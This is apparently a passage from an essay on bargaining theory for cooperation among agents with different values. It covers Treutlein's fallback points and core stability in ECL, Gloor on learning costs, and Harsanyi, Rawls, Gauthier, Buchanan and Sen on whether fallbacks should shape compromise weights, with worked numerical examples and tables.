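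Player 3's claim to 15 assumes that players 1 and 2 would stop cooperating with each other if it left. They would have no reason to stop, because player 3 wasn't contributing anything to them. The selfish fallback therefore protects player 3 from a loss that it can't prevent by refusing to join.

### A fallback that allows for other compromises

Treutlein proves that at least one outcome is always stable if utilities are additively separable and outsiders respond in the third way, by choosing the efficient compromises that help the group least. The proof uses Herbert Scarf's 1967 theorem that the core is never empty if the game is "balanced".

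Suppose there are three players, each pair could secure certain utilities for its two members, and each player would get the same utility from either of its pairs. Scarf's condition requires that all three players together can achieve these utilities at once. It makes a similar requirement for every other collection of groups among which the players could divide their time, with all members of a group giving it the same share.

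In Treutlein's model, the players can do this by each flipping a coin to decide which of their two agreements to carry out. Half the time, player 2 carries out its agreement with player 1, and the rest of the time it carries out its agreement with player 3. In the second case, player 2 is an outsider to player 1, but it still contributes at least the minimum that player 1 expected from outsiders. The same is true of player 3, so player 1 gets at least what its agreements would have given it. The coins don't need to match, because under additive separability the players' contributions are added together.

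The argument fails if outsiders are expected to respond selfishly. In the second example, 10 of player 3's 15 comes from players 1 and 2, who don't contribute it while they are cooperating with each other, so player 3 can't get 15 while players 1 and 2 get 8 each.

The theorem leads Treutlein to propose a different fallback. For each other party i, find the least that i would contribute to party j in any efficient compromise i might join. Party j's fallback is then

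dⱼ = the most j can contribute to its own goals + the sum of these minimum contributions

This is the best that j can do against the worst efficient response of the others. In the second example, player 3's fallback falls from 15 to 5, so the fallback point becomes (5, 5, 5). The outcome (8, 8, 5) is then stable, and with equal weights on players 1 and 2, any positive weight on player 3 up to 1/3 can select it. Player 3 can get more than 5 in a stable outcome only if the other two divide their gains unequally, and even then it gets at most 8.75.

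This fallback guarantees only that a stable outcome exists, although Treutlein describes it as guaranteeing stability. The Nash solution may still be unstable. With (5, 5, 5) as the fallback, it gives (7, 7, 11), but players 1 and 2 can still get 8 each by breaking away. In the first example, the new fallback is the same as the old one, (3, 3, 3), so the Nash solution doesn't change.

One way to make the Nash solution stable is to use a stable outcome as the fallback. If no group can improve on the fallback, no group can improve on an outcome that gives everyone at least as much. But all the parties together can't improve on a stable outcome either, so they couldn't all gain. They would also have to bargain over which stable outcome to start from.

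### Breaking away without contact

In ECL, players 1 and 2 can break away without meeting or signing anything, because each only has to stop giving weight to player 3. In the first example, if player 1 does this while player 2 still follows the Nash solution, each of them gets 4.67 instead of 4.33. If both do it, each gets 5. Player 3 never finds out, and couldn't retaliate even if it did.

But player 1's decision may be evidence about more than what player 2 does. Oesterheld's objection to excluding others through range normalisation applies here too, since others may be excluding player 1 in the same way. How strong the objection is depends on whether player 1 would lose anything by being excluded. If player 1 only interacts with player 3 in the positions above, it loses nothing, because player 3 contributes nothing to it in the Nash solution.

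Suppose instead that the same three value systems face each other in many regions, and each is equally often in player 3's position. If the other two always leave out whoever is in that position, each value system averages 4.33. If they always help all three, the average is 5, and under the Nash solution for each region it is 4.78. Two value systems that broke away from the third in every region would average only 4, because one of the two would be in the weak position in most regions. Helping everyone is therefore stable when the positions rotate, even though it isn't stable in any single region.

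The positions don't have to rotate evenly. If excluding others is conclusive evidence of being excluded in the same way, a value system does better by helping everyone as long as it is in player 3's position more than a fifth of the time. Agents that expect to be in that position less often have a reason to exclude weaker parties, and their decision may be poor evidence about what agents with worse prospects will do.

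Oesterheld thinks the only agents that others can ignore without this risk are those who don't take part in this kind of cooperation at all, because anyone who does take part knows that the rule won't affect them. He doesn't require the agents we help to be able to help us. In one of his examples, each person in a long line can take $2 or give the next person $5. Nobody can repay the person who helped them, but if they all think alike and don't know their places in line, everyone should give.

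This cooperation can break down if they learn their places. The first person has nobody behind them to receive money from, so they take the $2. The second person can predict this and does the same, and the same reasoning applies to each person down the line. A party that drops out because it can't gain may therefore cause others to drop out, including some that would have gained from full cooperation.

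### More parties

A compromise doesn't necessarily become less stable as the number of potential breakaway groups grows, from three pairs among three parties to more than a million groups among twenty. Suppose each of n parties has one unit of resources and its own goal, with square-root returns. If they all split their units evenly between the n goals, each goal gets √n. A smaller group would get less for each of its members, so nobody wants to leave.

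In the CLR post on cooperation heuristics, Lukas Gloor agrees that an ideal reasoner with unlimited computing power would include everyone. But he argues that including more value systems isn't always better for people who have to spend time learning how to help each one. Each newcomer also divides its attention among everyone, so adding participants doesn't give anyone control over all the newcomers' resources.

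Suppose it costs 5% of a unit to learn how to help each additional goal, and every party helps every other.

| Number of parties | Each gets, if learning is free | Each gets, if learning costs 5% per goal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.41 | 1.38 |
| 5 | 2.24 | 2 |
| 10 | 3.16 | 2.35 |
| 20 | 4.47 | 1 |

With twenty parties, learning to help one another uses up all the gains. Any ten of them could more than double their payoffs by breaking away. But they don't have to exclude anyone permanently. If the twenty stood in a circle and each learned to help only the next nine, everyone would get 2.35.

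Gloor recommends concentrating on the value systems one knows best, because they are easier to help. If we do this, civilisations whose values are unfamiliar to us will probably do the same with the values they know. He also expects clusters to form around shared priorities. Four value systems might all benefit from one project and another four from a second, and some might belong to several clusters. He suggests sometimes choosing at random to study a rare value system, so that rare values aren't forgotten.

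This is a milder form of exclusion than dropping player 3. Its purpose is to save effort, and a value system that one agent ignores may be familiar to another. But agents whose values are both rare and hard to understand could still end up with almost nothing, which would give them a reason to stay out.

Treutlein's results assume a finite number of parties. He notes that values may instead form a continuum, and that grouping similar values might not remove every problem this causes. There might also be about as many types of agent as there are agents. In that case, an agent could not ignore its own contribution to its goals, even in a very large universe, because few other agents would contribute to them. He suggests that this would be more like a bargain between a few players.

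### Parties with the same values

In the earlier example of two forest agents and one reef agent, each with one unit and square-root returns, the selfish fallback is 2 for forests and 1 for reefs. Treutlein's alternative fallback gives each forest agent only 1, because the other forest agent might make a deal with the reef agent and spend its whole unit on reefs. That deal is efficient for the two of them, because no other deal would produce as much for reefs. But the forest agent that made it would do better by working alone.

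The worst efficient response can therefore include compromises that violate the participation constraint. It can also combine responses that couldn't happen together, because it takes each outsider's smallest contribution separately.

If each agent counts as a party, the Nash solution from the selfish fallback gives forests 2.59 and reefs 1.51. From the alternative fallback, it gives forests 2.36 and reefs 1.86. The forest agents do worse under the alternative fallback because, under that fallback, they can't rely on each other.

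Requiring stability partly corrects this. The two forest agents can together produce 2 for forests whatever the reef agent does, so no stable outcome gives forests less than 2. More generally, a stable outcome gives agents who share a goal at least as much as they could guarantee for it by pooling their resources, even if none of them could guarantee that much alone.

A stable compromise can still tempt members to leave. No group can do better on its own than under equal weights for the two goals, but a forest agent would do better by staying out if the other two carried on as before. The core doesn't rule out this free riding, because it assumes that the remaining agents won't keep making the compromise the departing agent wants.

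## Should fallbacks affect the weights at all?

When A has 9 units and B has 1, equal weights are inadmissible only because A could get 3 on its own. Some philosophers think this fallback is no reason for A's goals to count for more. Others reply that A has no reason to keep an agreement that ignores its fallback. Harsanyi took both sides, depending on the question.

### Equal concern

Harsanyi had another argument for utilitarianism which, unlike his theorem, fixes the weights. Suppose someone must choose an outcome before knowing whether they will be A or B, and each is equally likely. Their expected utility is half of A's utility plus half of B's, so they choose equal weights, and A and B get 2.83 each. The choice doesn't depend on whether A or B controls the 9 units.

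This person has to compare A's utility with B's, which the theorem does not require. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Economics and Economic Justice* adds that the utility this person uses may not be the utility a utilitarian would add up. A very risk-averse person might come close to following maximin, the rule of ranking outcomes by how well the worst-off party does. In this example, maximin also gives each party 2.83.

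Harsanyi treated bargaining as a separate subject from ethics. In a 1977 essay on morality and rational behaviour, he described game theory as the study of individuals who rationally pursue their own interests, and ethics as the study of rational behaviour that serves the common interests of society. In his work on bargaining, he measured gains from the threat point. Gauthier (1986) rejects that baseline in *Morals by agreement*.

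If A and B can use their resources to undo each other's goals, Harsanyi's ethics gives them equal weights, while his bargaining theory gives A 1.73 times B's weight. These answers are compatible because his ethics is about how much each party's goals should matter, and his bargaining theory is about what rational bargainers would settle for.

### Threat advantage

The philosopher Richard Braithwaite's 1954 lecture *Theory of Games as a Tool for the Moral Philosopher* (published in 1955) uses bargaining theory to settle a dispute between two neighbours. Luke plays classical piano, Matthew plays jazz trumpet, and each disturbs the other. Braithwaite concluded that Matthew should play on 26 evenings for every 17 on which Luke plays.

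In *Justice as Fairness*, Rawls (1958) traces Matthew's larger share to a "threat advantage". Matthew would rather both play at once than neither play, while Luke prefers silence, so Luke has more to lose if they fail to agree. If their preferences were reversed, Luke would have the advantage.

Rawls then supposes that Matthew is a drummer who doesn't care whether Luke plays, and that Luke is a violinist. Braithwaite's method would let Matthew play as often as he likes. Matthew already gets everything he wants without a deal, so Luke has nothing to offer him, and any compromise that gave Luke a quiet evening would violate Matthew's participation constraint. Rawls concludes that the method has left out morality.

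In Rawls's own procedure, people agree on principles for judging complaints before they know which complaints will arise. The principles bind everyone later, so nobody can tailor them to their own situation. Rawls thinks people would start from equality and allow an inequality only if every party gains from it.

This is also a participation constraint, but it measures gains from equality rather than from what each party could get alone. For A and B, an equal division of all the resources gives each 2.83. That outcome is on the Pareto frontier, so no inequality could benefit both, and the weights must be equal. With equal weights, A would do better by staying out. Rawls largely avoids this problem by considering people who already share institutions and are equal enough in power that nobody can dominate the rest.

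In a later book, quoted in *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle* (Otsuka 2025), Rawls similarly says that a fair agreement must eliminate the bargaining advantages that build up in any society over time.

Sen (1970) makes a related objection about labour markets in *Collective choice and social welfare*. Workers who would starve without a job may accept terrible conditions. Even if the contract divides the gains symmetrically, the workers may be exploited because their fallback was so bad.

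For example, suppose a job produces $100 a day, the employer's utility is its profit, and the worker's utility is the square root of their income. If the worker could get $25 a day without the job, the Nash bargaining solution sets the wage at about $59. If the worker would otherwise have nothing, and so needs the money more, it sets the wage at only about $33.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports two general doubts about using bargaining theory as a theory of justice. Brian Barry argued that a fallback reflecting the parties' relative strength leaves very little room for redistribution. John Roemer argued that utilities leave out too much information. For example, if two people have to decide who gets a prize they can't divide, both the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions select a fair lottery, whether the prize is $1 for either winner or $1 for one and $10 for the other.

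### Comparing utilitarian and bargaining weights

Menahem Yaari's *Rawls, Edgeworth, Shapley, Nash* (1981) examines these traditions together. One way to compare them formally is to give a utilitarian rule and a maximin rule the same weights and see which outcomes they select. The utilitarian rule maximises the weighted sum of the parties' gains. The maximin rule maximises the smallest weighted gain, which for A and B means making the weighted gains equal. In the table, both rules measure gains from the selfish fallback, (3, 1).

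| Ratio of A's weight to B's | Utilitarian rule: A and B get | Maximin rule: A and B get |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.83 and 2.83 | 3.65 and 1.65 |
| 1.82 | 3.51 and 1.92 | 3.51 and 1.92 |
| 3 | 3.79 and 1.26 | 3.38 and 2.14 |

Giving A more weight helps A under the utilitarian rule but hurts it under maximin, where a smaller gain for A is then enough to match B's. The two rules therefore agree at only one ratio, 1.82, which is also the ratio at the Nash solution. Anyone drawn to both rules might see this as an argument for the Nash weights.

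But the result depends on the fallback. If both rules measure utility from zero, which is what a party gets when nobody spends anything on its goals, they agree on a ratio of 1 and each party gets 2.83. The Nash weights differ from equal weights only because gains are measured from (3, 1), a choice Rawls and Sen dispute.

In *On Dividing Justly*, Yaari and Bar-Hillel (1984) compared utilitarian, maximin and bargaining rules with people's ethical judgements, and studied how far differences in needs, tastes and beliefs can account for unequal shares. A bargaining rule based only on utilities can't distinguish someone who needs a thing from someone who merely likes it.

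### What the parties have before they agree

Gauthier and the economist James Buchanan both think the fallback should affect the terms of an agreement. They disagree about whether the fallback should include what a party can take by force.

In *Constitutional Contract*, a chapter of a 1975 book, Buchanan imagines two people on an island without laws. Each can produce goods, steal from the other and defend what they have. They reach a "natural equilibrium", in which neither can do better by changing only their own behaviour. Both are spending effort on attack and defence, so both would gain by agreeing to disarm.

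For Buchanan, this equilibrium is the only position that stands out before there is a contract. A position in which people keep whatever they produce has no special status, and some people might prefer the equilibrium to it. If one person is much stronger than the other, the first contract might even resemble slavery, with the weaker person working for slightly more than they could get otherwise. Buchanan offers this mainly to explain how rights could emerge among unequal people.

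Gauthier excludes gains from coercion. His "proviso" forbids making yourself better off through an interaction that makes someone else worse off, unless you must do so to avoid becoming worse off yourself. Better and worse off are measured against what would happen if the other person were absent. Lehning explains in *Right Constraints?* that Gauthier bases agreement on rights, whereas Buchanan derives rights from the contract.

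Suppose A and B live on the same island. B spends its only unit on raiding and takes 2 units from A, while A spends 3 units on defence. That leaves A with 4 units and B with 2. With square-root returns, Buchanan's fallback is (2, 1.41). If Gauthier's proviso rules out the raids, his fallback is (3, 1).

| Fallback | Admissible ratios of A's weight to B's | Ratio at the Nash solution | A gets | B gets |
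|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gauthier: no raids | 1.13 to 3.87 | 1.82 | 3.51 | 1.92 |
| Buchanan: raids included | 0.58 to 2.65 | 1.16 | 3.03 | 2.61 |

Gauthier uses a different rule from the Nash solution. Koons (1994), in *Gauthier and the Rationality of Justice*, describes it as maximising the smallest relative benefit. This rule is very similar to the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which gives A 3.50 and B 1.94 with the fallback at (3, 1), so the choice of fallback matters far more here than the choice between these rules.

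Gauthier argues that A would have no reason to keep an agreement based on Buchanan's fallback. In a passage quoted in *24. Morals by Agreement* (2009), he says of a deal offered after a seizure, "I may be compelled to accept, but I will not voluntarily comply." *Liberties, Not Rights* (Torek, 1994) sets out two reasons: the threat to return to raiding is not credible, because everyone would lose if raiding resumed, and rewarding a raider encourages others to raid before they bargain.

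In the example, the first reason is only partly convincing. B gets 1.41 by raiding and only 1 by living on its own unit, so A can't expect B to disarm for nothing. But if A offers B 1.92, B would lose by going back to raiding. B's ability to raid therefore sets a minimum for A's offer, but doesn't by itself justify an offer of 2.61.

Torek also argues that the proviso protects less than Gauthier thinks. Suppose some good falls from the sky and lands on you. If you had been absent, it would have landed on the ground and I could have taken it. Taking it from you therefore makes me no better off than I would have been in your absence, so the proviso allows it. If A's 9 units are a windfall of this kind, Gauthier's fallback might not be (3, 1).

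If A and B are in distant regions, B couldn't reach A's resources even if A didn't exist, so Torek's objection doesn't apply. Without contact, neither can raid the other, and Buchanan's and Gauthier's fallbacks are both normally the same as the selfish fallback.

Buchanan's and Gauthier's fallbacks may differ if A gains slightly from harming B's goals. Buchanan's would include the harm. Gauthier's would exclude it if A just likes to see B's goals fail, because A couldn't get this benefit in B's absence. But if the harm is a side effect of work that A would do anyway, Gauthier's proviso allows it. Torek illustrates this with one of Gauthier's examples, in which someone dumps waste in a river and harms a person downstream. The polluter gains nothing from that person's presence, so the pollution need not violate the proviso.

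Rawls's drummer is in the same position as the polluter. He would enjoy playing just as much if Luke didn't exist, so the proviso gives Luke no claim to a quiet evening, and ruling out coercion doesn't answer Rawls's complaint.

### What agents will join and what is just

People often reconcile the two sides by saying that the participation constraint determines which compromises self-interested agents will join, but not which are just. This fits Harsanyi's division between ethics and bargaining. Rawls also accepts game theory as an account of how rational but amoral egoists might behave. Buchanan's slave contract shows why the distinction is attractive, since both parties gain from the contract but hardly anyone would call it just.

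Gauthier can't accept this reconciliation, because he wants to derive morality from what rational people would agree to. He needs a fair starting point because he has no separate standard of justice to correct the result.

Even people who accept it can't ignore the fallback when they recommend weights. Someone equally concerned about A and B would start from equal weights, but if A is free to refuse, they would raise A's weight to 1.13 times B's, because B would lose much more if A stayed out.

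The distinction also becomes less clear when agents already care about one another. Suppose A comes to value B's goal as much as its original goal, while B still cares only about its own. Without a compromise, A splits its 9 units evenly and produces 2.12 for each goal. B adds 1 to its own goal, for a total of 3.12. Equal weights on the two goals would give each 2.83, so B would now refuse them. B will join only if its goal has at least 1.25 times as much weight as A's original goal.

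A's concern for B has raised B's fallback, so the participation constraint now requires the trade to give B even more. The constraint no longer reflects only self-interest, because A's fallback utility includes its moral concern for B. Getting back to the original fallback would require an ethical judgment about which of A's preferences should count in the bargain. *Gender and Cooperative Conflicts* (Sen, 1987) discusses a similar problem within households, where the outcome also depends on how people perceive their own interests and contributions.

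Another problem arises when a party has nothing to offer. It often comes up in discussions of how social contract theories treat animals and people with severe disabilities. Koons explains that Gauthier's argument requires everyone to be worse off under universal injustice than under universal justice. If A has 9 units and B has none, a self-interested A can only lose by giving weight to B's goals, so the argument gives A no reason to do so.

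The reconciliation allows B to have a claim of justice, but it doesn't give A a reason to honour it. If A cared about B's goals a tenth as much as its own, it would devote about 1% of its resources to them. Measured by its own goals, A would lose 0.015, while B would gain 0.3. A would do this because it cares about B, and no bargaining rule that protects A's selfish fallback could require it.
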